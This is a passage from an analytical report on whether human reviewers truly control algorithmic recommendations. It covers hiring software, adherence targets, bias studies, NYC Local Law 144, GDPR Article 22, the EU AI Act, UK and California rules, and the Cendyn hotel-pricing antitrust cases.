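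Lever, another recruiting system, comes closer to measuring agreement. Lever's *Visual Insights* describes a dashboard that compares candidates the AI matched to a job with those it didn't, including how many from each group the employer hired. The dashboard also lists each candidate's match result, current stage and responsible employee. From that list, an employer could work out how often each recruiter advanced unmatched candidates. Lever presents the dashboard as a way to show how matching affects hiring, and doesn't mention ranking recruiters by how often they agree with the AI.

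Metaview, which sells a tool that groups job applications by fit, gives advice on overrides that many suppliers in other industries could copy. It tells employers that there is "no right number" of overrides, but that they should count overrides in both directions and check how candidates advanced despite a low rating did at the next stage. It also says recruiters shouldn't reject anyone without reading the application. The weak point is that recruiters who can't explain an override in one sentence are told to wait and ask the hiring manager, while those who agree with a rating but can't explain why are not.

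There is little public evidence of adherence targets in hiring. These suppliers' guides describe measures of use, speed and results, but nothing like the 1% target at naviHealth. An employer could set its own target, and the adoption figure would make it easy to set one for usage. For most recruiters, though, the pressure probably comes from having to get through 500 applications in an afternoon. Suppliers offer to reduce that workload, and Workday's *AI Recruiting Software* advertises a 70% decrease in "manual recruiter reviews". An employer may reasonably want that, but it can't then describe its recruiters as a check on the applications they no longer review.

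### When managers overrule a hiring test

The best evidence for limiting managers' discretion comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced an online job test at different times in different places. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they liked.

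An earlier abstract of *Discretion in Hiring*, which covers 131 locations, reports that testing lengthened the time workers stayed in the job by about 15%. That matters to an employer that has to recruit and train a replacement whenever someone leaves.

The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when their applicant pools were similar. If managers had mostly been acting on something useful they noticed in person, their exceptions should have improved the results. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

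This is a proper measure of agreement, because it compares the person a manager hired with the people the manager could have hired. It is a limited guide to individual decisions. Nobody randomly assigned managers to make exceptions, and a manager may hire a yellow applicant because the green one has taken another job. The result is also an average, so some managers may have judged applicants well, as the car-parts buyers did with new products, and a blanket rule against exceptions would have stopped them too.

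Tenure is also an incomplete measure of a good hire. A worker who leaves after two months for a better job counts as a bad hire, and one who stays for years because no one else will have them counts as a good one. A test that predicts tenure could therefore favour people with few alternatives. Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers were accepting shorter tenure to get more productive workers, and found no sign of this in the firms that recorded output per hour. They said less about whether workers were pleasant to customers or helped their colleagues, which managers may also have been hiring for. Neither tenure nor output shows whether the test was fair to the people it marked red.

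An employer should be especially careful about using this study to defend CV grades. The test in the study helped select people who stayed longer, whereas a HiredScore grade measures how well a CV fits a job description that someone in the company wrote, perhaps in a hurry. Workday's *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026), a release note, describes an optional new version in which a large language model checks each requirement separately. Applicants who meet all the basic requirements it checks get an A or B, so a carelessly written requirement of ten years' experience can lower a good candidate with eight years to a C. The new version explains each conclusion on the candidate's profile, but this helps only if a recruiter opens the profile.

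### How far people follow a biased recommendation

Human reviewers also have to catch discrimination, and an experiment suggests they may do so badly. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs, including nurse practitioner and housekeeper. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, whose race was signalled by their names and membership of student or professional groups. Participants chose with no AI, with a simulated AI whose recommendations had no racial bias, or with one whose recommendations were moderately or severely biased towards one group.

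The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that even people who rated the AI as poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some of the severe-bias conditions.

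The 90% figure probably overstates how much people would defer to the AI in ordinary hiring. Because the candidates were equally good, participants gave up nothing by following the AI, and they might have resisted if it had recommended someone plainly worse. But discrimination is also hardest to notice when candidates are equal, because each choice looks defensible by itself and the pattern appears only across many choices. A recruiter who sees one vacancy at a time may never see it.

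Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas (here, race with status), were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes. This reduced a large effect only slightly, and the experiment can't show whether the improvement would last over weeks of recruiting. Correcting the AI's recommendations would do much more, since people working with the neutral AI showed no racial preference.

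Newer research from Stanford HAI, *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, uses recommendations from a real hiring tool and reports significant adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants. Among people who applied for four positions that used the same supplier's tool, 10% were rejected every time, a higher share than if the companies had decided independently.

A shared supplier can increase the share of applicants who are rejected everywhere. Suppose four employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, about 6% of people who apply to all four will be rejected by all of them. If all four use the same score and the same cut-off for similar jobs, the figure could approach 50%. The Stanford data cover the tool's recommendations, so recruiters could in principle still advance some of these people, but only by opening applications the tool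 had ranked low. An employer auditing its own recruiters would not discover this pattern, because it sees only its own rejection of each applicant.

### How an employer's own account decides whether the law applies

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers hiring software only if it substantially assists or replaces "discretionary decision making". Employers that use a covered tool must have it independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023.

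The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. As *Null Compliance* sets out, an employer's use of a score, ranking or similar output falls under the law in any of three situations:

1. The employer relies on the output alone and considers nothing else.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other factor.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that someone reached by other means.

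Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one needs an audit. The first writes in its hiring policy that the grade is the main factor. The second writes that recruiters consider the grade along with experience, education and their own judgment. If recruiters at both companies open the top 50 applications and reject the rest, applicants get the same treatment, but the law seems not to cover the second company because of its written policy.

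The first situation seems to apply to the 450 unopened applications, since nobody considered anything except the grade. The employer could fairly reply that the grade only set the reading order, that the recruiter stopped after finding enough good people, and that sorting by application date would also have left 450 unread. That reply is more convincing if recruiters read further down whenever the top of the list is weak, and much less convincing if they always filter out the Cs and Ds. The supplier's description doesn't settle the matter either. Greenhouse calls its tool "assistive AI" and offers employers a notice telling applicants that staff "review all output from Talent Matching". An employer that posts the notice should check that it is true.

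Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so outsiders can't tell who is breaking it. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers might have been ignoring the law, might have had no tool that it covered, or might have decided that their recruiters kept enough discretion for it not to apply. The researchers call a missing audit "null compliance" because it could have any of these explanations.

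Employers also have a reason to choose the reading of the law that spares them an audit. It doesn't forbid biased tools, but a published audit showing bias could help applicants sue under other laws. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year and notes that discrimination cases can cost much more.

Even a published audit may describe a different use of the tool from the employer's. For tools that give scores, the city's method compares how often each group scores above the median. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined 116 audits and criticised them for using measures that don't match how employers use the tools. The table shows how much this mismatch can matter if the 500 applicants come from two groups of 250.

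| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 130 (52%) | 120 (48%) | 0.92 |
| Reached the top 50 | 35 (14%) | 15 (6%) | 0.43 |

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The audit would show a ratio of 0.92, but the recruiter who opened only the top 50 was choosing from a list with a ratio of 0.43.

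The audits also often relied on poor data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of them lacked race or sex information for some applicants. Employers may also use data pooled from other companies, so an audit can contain little or no data from the employer that posts it. At least one audit used randomly generated scores.

The city has done little to check employers' own accounts. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department has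 committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out the bias audits the law requires, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

The law places duties on employers, not suppliers, although applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* are trying to hold a supplier liable under discrimination law. The law has still changed at least one product, Dayforce, which doesn't display grades for applicants who live in New York City.

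### Check what recruiters opened

An assessor can check records instead of relying on the employer's account. The most useful record lists every application for a sample of vacancies, with its grade or rank, whether anyone opened it before the decision, for how long, and whether it was rejected in bulk. Greenhouse can export an applicant's match category at the time the employer advanced or rejected them, which matters because grades change when the employer edits its criteria. If recruiters opened 90% of applications graded A and 2% of those graded D, the grade determines who gets a human review, regardless of the written hiring policy.

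The employer can't tell from those records whether the unread applicants were any good. To find out, it can have a recruiter read a random 50 of the 450 applications with the grades hidden, mixed with some from the top so that the recruiter can't guess which are which. In the example, the 50 would include about three suitable people on average, with only about a 3% chance of including none. At two minutes each, reading the 50 takes an hour and 40 minutes. An employer with many similar vacancies could spread the sample across them and read five from each. The employer should read the sample before sending the rejections, so that it can still interview anyone it wrongly passed over.

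## Apply the philosophical and legal tests of human control

Suppose an employer decides that a recruiter should read every application. A supplier's software recommends an interview or a rejection for each applicant, and company policy lets the recruiter refuse any recommendation. The recruiter has two minutes per application and a target of following 97% of the recommendations, which counts towards their annual appraisal.

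The recruiter can reject at most six recommendations in a day of 200 applications and still meet the target. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a recruiter who spotted all 20 errors would have to accept 14 of them.

A person has read every application and could have changed any single result. Philosophers and lawmakers have devised several tests of whether that is enough for human control. This arrangement fails some of them but may well pass others.

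### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep control over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed account of what control meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply one. They argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to affect what matters. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

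Tracking means that the whole decision-making system, including its people and screens, must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The test is whether the outcome would change if a relevant fact changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs but was really detecting snow in the background, so it answered correctly only until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

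In the hiring example, suppose the software recommends rejecting an applicant because of a three-year gap in her CV. Her letter explains that she was caring for her father, and the recruiter thinks she deserves an interview. She gets the interview only if the recruiter hasn't already used all six of the day's refusals. Her result therefore depends on how many other mistakes the software made that day, which has nothing to do with her suitability. The arrangement fails the tracking condition, at least if her suitability is what should count.

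The employer could dispute that last point. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the reasons a system must respond to may be those of a designer, manager or lawmaker rather than its user. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. An employer that knew about the 14 errors and preferred speed could argue that the arrangement was doing what the employer wanted. But that argument puts the employer in control, so it could no longer present the recruiter as the person who decides.

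Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon.

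Hiring can have the same gap. The supplier's engineers know that one recommendation in ten is wrong, but regard hiring as the customer's business. The head of recruitment accepts responsibility for hiring, but assumes from the 97% target that the software is right 97% of the time. The supplier could easily close this gap by telling the head of recruitment the error rate, but the tracking problem would remain until the employer changed the target.

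Neither condition requires someone to approve each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control in advance and from a distance, if they understand the system and restrict it to suitable uses. By that standard, a landlord who sets careful limits for auto-acceptance might have more control over rents than the recruiter has over 200 applications.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

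Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person doing the overseeing. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if they meet four conditions:

1. Causal power: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
2. Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
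3. Self-control: they can choose any available course of action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
4. Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

The recruiter still has causal power, because refusing a recommended rejection gets the applicant an interview. Sterz and colleagues distinguish fake options, such as a stop button that doesn't work, from real options that are unattractive. Refusing is a real option, even if a worse appraisal makes it unattractive. If a manager routinely reversed the recruiter's refusals, the recruiter would lose causal power as well.

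The two-minute limit reduces the recruiter's epistemic access. Two minutes may be enough to read a CV, but probably not to check a doubtful claim or find out why the software gave a low score. Seeing the recommendation first can make this worse, because people then tend to notice the information that agrees with it. By the 180th application, tiredness may also weaken the recruiter's self-control.

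The adherence target mainly undermines the recruiter's intentions, because the recruiter may want to give applicants a fair hearing but also wants a good appraisal. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after an override may let a recommendation stand if they doubt they could justify rejecting it.

Some evidence suggests that employees put their organisation's interests first even without a target. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes hiring and lending experiments that the European Commission's research service ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests above fairness even when nobody had stated those interests. Removing a written target may therefore achieve little if employees still know what management wants.

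Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm that performance targets can do. From 2016 to 2019, the government compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent many of them debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices. According to the EDPS, they could in theory understand and override the system, but many processed notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

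The time limit and the target weaken the recruiter's control in different ways, and fixing one can leave the other in place. If the employer allows ten minutes per application but keeps the target, the recruiter reads 40 applications a day, about four of which come with a wrong recommendation, and can refuse only one recommendation. A careful recruiter may identify all four errors and still let three through. If the employer drops the target but keeps the two-minute limit, the recruiter can refuse freely but will probably miss more of the errors.

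Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. In the ten-minute version, the recruiter has enough time to meet all three conditions, and so becomes responsible for errors that the target discourages them from correcting. Fischer and Ravizza excuse people who act under coercive threats, but a poor appraisal is a much milder threat, so it might reduce the recruiter's blame without removing it. An employer that allows more time but keeps the target may mostly be shifting blame to its staff.

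The conditions may also affect one another. In an experiment that ended in a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Their feelings may not match what they knew, but someone who feels that their choice makes no difference has little reason to look closely. An adherence target also gives an overseer conflicting interests. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could encourage better intentions, but accepts that designers may be unable to help when an overseer has such a conflict.

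### When the supplier's score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Europe's data protection authorities say in joint guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", so an employer can't get around the word "solely" just by having someone click "approve" at the end.

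The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused OQ a loan, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general description and argued that its customers made the decisions. RealPage used much the same defence when it said landlords were free to reject its prices.

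According to Michalsons, the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the court relied on the German court's account that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender might be unable to explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no duty to.

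Under the ruling, the duties in Article 22 can fall on the company that produces the score, according to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*. A supplier that pushes its customers to follow its recommendations more closely therefore strengthens the argument that it makes the decisions itself.

Suppose the hiring software recommends rejecting 160 of the 200 applicants, and the recruiter uses all six refusals to keep six of them. The employer still rejects the other 154, or 96%, which looks a lot like "almost all cases". The employer could reply that the recruiter would have rejected most of them anyway, and support this with judgments the recruiter recorded before seeing the recommendations. But a target is harder to defend than a high adherence rate, because the employer decided in advance how often the recruiter should follow the software.

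The court's wording covers credit agencies and people's ability to pay, so it doesn't settle how courts should treat hiring scores. Its reasoning could plausibly extend to them, since a job is also a contract. In the public sector, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) advised the government in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) on how far Article 22 applies to automated tools that select tax returns and benefit applications.

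### What the data protection authorities expect

The same Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the most detailed guidance on human reviewers. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), covers nearly every feature of the recruiter's job. Reviewers should consider all the relevant factors, including facts the algorithm lacks, and understand roughly how it reaches its results. They need enough time, although the draft sets no minimum because the right amount depends on the decision. The authority warns that daily quotas and commercial targets can leave reviewers too little time to decide well, and that reviewers who expect punishment for a mistake may be afraid to overrule the algorithm.

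The draft cites a case from Poland that closely resembles adherence tracking. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result, but a handbook told them that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Advisers rarely overruled the algorithm. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides, and that advisers had heavy workloads and too little training. Fear of being recorded was therefore only one of several causes.

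Even so, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's results, as a starting point for further investigation. It also warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the algorithm. Reporting rejections by type of recommendation instead of by reviewer, as a hospital can do with its alerts, would reduce that risk.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance requires suitable timing, manageable workloads, genuine power to override, and monitoring that includes override rates. The recruiter formally has that power, but the employer would struggle to show that the recruiter can use it freely or that 200 applications a day is a manageable workload.

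The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, reached similar conclusions in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, a rule that staff do no other tasks while reviewing, and the power to halt a whole system without risk of reprisal. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and doesn't test legal compliance, but DLA Piper considers it useful to companies preparing for the EU's AI Act.

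The EDPS also says in its checklist that if people must intervene often to prevent harm, the system has a design problem and shouldn't be used until someone fixes it. In the hiring example, 20 justified refusals a day would be a reason to repair or withdraw the software. The supplier's adherence target hides that evidence by keeping refusals down to six. In its 2025 document, the EDPS had already recommended that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when their staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

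### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI tools and their use, whether or not a decision counts as automated under the GDPR. The Act generally classes software as "high-risk" if it filters job applications, evaluates job candidates or assesses people's creditworthiness. Human oversight of high-risk systems must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

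The employer in the example could reasonably argue that it complies. It has trained the recruiter, its policy gives them authority, and the software has a button for refusing recommendations. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or mentions performance targets, and Article 26 leaves the deploying organisation free to organise its own resources when it carries out the supplier's oversight measures. A regulator could answer that two minutes per case is not "necessary support", or that the recruiter lacks the authority the Act requires if they lose marks for using it. Both of the regulator's arguments seem sound, but the Act does not state either explicitly, so the regulator would have to make the case for them.

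No regulator can enforce these duties yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is more useful than the Act to someone challenging the employer's arrangement.

### The UK and California

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

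The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. Inside Privacy quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer can now use solely automated decisions more freely if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and get a person to intervene. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The change gives applicants less protection from automation, but employers also have less reason to pretend that a hurried recruiter is deciding. The employer in the example could admit that the software decides and have its recruiters handle appeals, where they would have more time for each case.

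The UK guidance is less settled than the Dutch. The ICO opened its draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow. According to Chambers, an employer must make sure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. The recruiter could meet that description. But in its impact assessment of the draft (ICO, 2026), the ICO acknowledges evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

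California's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. As adopted, they require businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, to comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, they must do three things:

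1. Know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. Review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
3. Have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the recruiter meets all three requirements, the rules don't cover the software, and the employer doesn't have to give applicants the notices, opt-outs or explanations that would otherwise be required. The recruiter understands the recommendation and has formal authority, so the dispute would probably be about whether anyone can "review and analyze" an application in two minutes. The rules set no minimum time and don't mention targets. Like New York City's Local Law 144, they give employers a reason to describe their staff as more independent than they are.

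### How the tests compare

The table shows what each test requires of the arrangement. For Article 22, it includes the Dutch authority's draft guidance, which is much more specific than the article.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Time | Information | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The outcome changes when relevant human reasons do | At least one person understands the system and its effects | No separate requirement | The system responds to the relevant facts | The person who understands the system also accepts that others may hold them responsible |
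| Sterz and colleagues | The overseer can make a real difference | Helpful, but not a separate condition | Enough to understand and act | Enough to recognise a risk and reduce it | The overseer wants to reduce risk |
| GDPR Article 22, with guidance from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | The reviewer can overrule the algorithm in practice | Understands both the decision and the algorithm | Enough for the decision, with no fixed minimum | All relevant factors, including some the algorithm lacks | No punishment for overruling; caution about targets |
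| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Necessary competence and training | Not mentioned, but perhaps part of "necessary support" | The system's capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output | Awareness of automation bias; targets not mentioned |
| UK Article 22A | Involvement must be meaningful | Not specified in the article | Not specified in the article | The extent of profiling must be considered | Not specified in the article |
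| California's rules | Can make or change the decision | Can interpret and use the output | Not specified | The output and other relevant information | Not specified |

Every test covers authority in some way, and authority is the easiest requirement for an organisation to meet on paper. The legislation covers incentives least, although an adherence target does most of its harm through them. An assessor who relies only on the wording of the AI Act or California's rules could approve the recruiter's arrangement without asking how the appraisal works. The Dutch guidance is a better basis for an inspection, even outside Europe.

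### Green's objection to human-oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rules can do more harm than good. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by automation, some emphasise human discretion, and others require oversight to be meaningful.

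Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. Evidence shows they often follow wrong recommendations and override right ones, and that explanations and training don't reliably help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a related point in 1983, which EDPS quotes. She argued that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then give the operator "an impossible task" by asking them to check that it is working.

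The second objection is that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. A government that cannot justify letting an algorithm decide who gets benefits can have an official sign each decision and then present the algorithm as mere advice. The public worries less even though the algorithm is no better, and the official can be blamed when something goes wrong. The recruiter could serve the same purpose. If an applicant complains about the software, the employer can reply that a person read the application.

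Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone has been harmed.

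Sterz and colleagues reply that the research is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Operators have caught automated systems' errors in some settings, and better design can help. In one method, the software produces a set of possible answers that has a known probability of containing the correct one. If the set contains only one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Because the method gives people a narrower job than checking everything, the improvement suggests that some of the failures Green describes come from badly designed jobs.

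Robodebt supports both sides. Staff had the means to override the system but worked under targets that rewarded volume, so their failure doesn't prove that people are incapable of oversight. But their involvement didn't stop the scheme, and a rule that only required a human reviewer would have done little to help the people who received the notices.

Institutional approval also has limits. An agency approves a tool at one moment, but the software, the staff and the pressure on them keep changing. A tool that works well on average will still make mistakes about particular people, and someone has to be able to correct those mistakes. Article 22 gives the people affected a right they can use without waiting for an institution to act. Green's proposal is also designed for governments, and a private employer has no electorate to approve its hiring software. A regulator or a works council could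 review the employer's evidence instead, but the public would probably see fewer of the details.

The two approaches are compatible. The strongest part of Green's proposal is that organisations must produce evidence before they use a tool. An organisation that relies on human review to justify a tool should have to show that its own reviewers catch errors while working at their usual speed and under their usual targets, for example with a signal-detection test that uses planted errors. The employer in the example could not pass such a test, because its target rules out a good result.

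## Decide who answers for the outcome

When a recommendation harms someone, each party can blame another. The supplier says it only gave advice, the deploying organisation says a trained professional made the decision, and the user says the target left little choice. An assessor can test these claims by asking what each party controlled, knew and gained.

Each party can be fully responsible for its own part in an outcome, because one party's fault doesn't reduce another's. If a hospital sets a dangerous target, a doctor's careless click doesn't make the target any less dangerous. Courts apply narrower tests that depend on which law the injured person invokes. Two American appeals courts considered the same hotel-pricing software within a year of each other and reached opposite results.

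### One hotel-pricing product in two appeals courts

Cendyn's GuestRev recommends room prices at least once a day, using data each hotel supplies. According to hotel guests who sued, a hotel can put the software on "autopilot", which sends its recommended prices straight to the hotel's system. A manager who wants a different price needs "override permissions". The guests also cited Cendyn's advertised 90% acceptance rate.

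The guests brought separate cases over casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Trial judges dismissed both before the guests could demand internal documents, so the appeals courts had to assume the allegations were true.

Judge Bea (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, ruled against the Las Vegas guests. He held that the hotels' licences for the software did not restrain competition in hotel rooms. The licences let each hotel price its rooms by its own judgment. A hotel might follow the advice very often because it trusted the software or found it convenient. Bea compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels what their guests want, where the hotels would learn the same things but still have every reason to compete.

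The guests had dropped their appeal on a separate claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software. The hotels' freedom to refuse its recommendations would not have defeated that claim, because competitors can agree to follow recommendations that bind none of them. Bea cited an older case in which car dealers broke the law by agreeing to use a non-binding price list as a starting point. The opinion also left open what would happen if Cendyn shared hotels' confidential data, or if a hotel gave a supplier binding control over its prices.

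The Atlantic City guests did pursue the claim that the hotels had an agreement, and in July 2026 the Third Circuit let their case go ahead in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*. The guests alleged that Cendyn's software combined current, non-public prices and occupancy figures from competing hotels, and that each hotel knew the others were supplying such data. They also alleged that Cendyn told hotels to override its prices only in "need and extreme circumstances", and scored each hotel on how often it did so.

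Everyone in that case accepted that the hotels had the final say on prices. The Third Circuit held that this did not defeat the claim, because competitors who agree on prices break the law even if they don't always stick to those prices. The court treated the 90% acceptance rate and the difficulty of overriding recommendations as support for an agreement. It added that the claim might well have failed if the hotels had routinely departed from them.

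The evidence also included the hotels' pricing. A casino-hotel has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms, since a guest who pays $80 less for a room may lose $120 at the tables. Yet in 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. US prices in general rose by about 14% over those years, so the increase after inflation was closer to 9%. The court could think of no explanation for such pricing except collusion. In the Las Vegas case, however, Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in a hotel leaving more rooms empty to make more profit.

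Lawyers disagree about how far the rulings conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that they are largely compatible, because the Atlantic City guests alleged pooled confidential data and an agreement between hotels, both of which were missing from the Las Vegas appeal. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues see a potential conflict that could lead to Supreme Court review (*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, 2026). The Supreme Court had declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026 (Arcieri, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026), three months before the Atlantic City ruling. Declining a case doesn't mean the Court agrees with the lower court's decision.

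Arnold & Porter's view is more convincing on the law, since the courts were deciding different claims. But the courts also interpreted the same 90% figure differently, one as a possible sign of trust or convenience and the other as support for collusion. The figure alone isn't enough to show which interpretation is right. It comes from Cendyn's marketing, and according to the Las Vegas opinion, the record did not contain the actual rate for the hotels in the case. It is also unclear how Cendyn counted prices that autopilot uploaded without review.

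Override permissions are ambiguous too. A hotel may reserve them for senior staff to stop receptionists cutting prices. They are better evidence of the supplier's control if Cendyn decided who could have them, or if a hotel risked something by using them. The Las Vegas complaint did not say who had permission or how to get it. The Atlantic City guests now have a chance to find out, but they will have to support their allegations with evidence.

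Antitrust law is concerned with whether competing businesses make independent decisions, and neither opinion addresses whether an individual revenue manager was free to refuse. A hotel that switches on autopilot and never checks a price again could still win if it made that choice alone. An assessor therefore shouldn't cite the Las Vegas ruling as proof that a person was deciding. California has since addressed pressure from suppliers more directly, with a law against coercing others to adopt an algorithm's recommended price.

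The three questions give a more detailed answer than either ruling. If the allegations are true, Cendyn controlled the scoring, knew how often each hotel overrode its prices and gained a selling point from high acceptance rates. The hotels controlled the final prices, knew that competitors' data shaped them and gained from higher room rates. A junior manager without permission to override prices controlled almost nothing and bears little responsibility.

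### When a supplier acts as the employer's agent

US federal law prohibits employers from discriminating, and it defines "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. A software company that takes over part of an employer's hiring may therefore itself be liable for discrimination.

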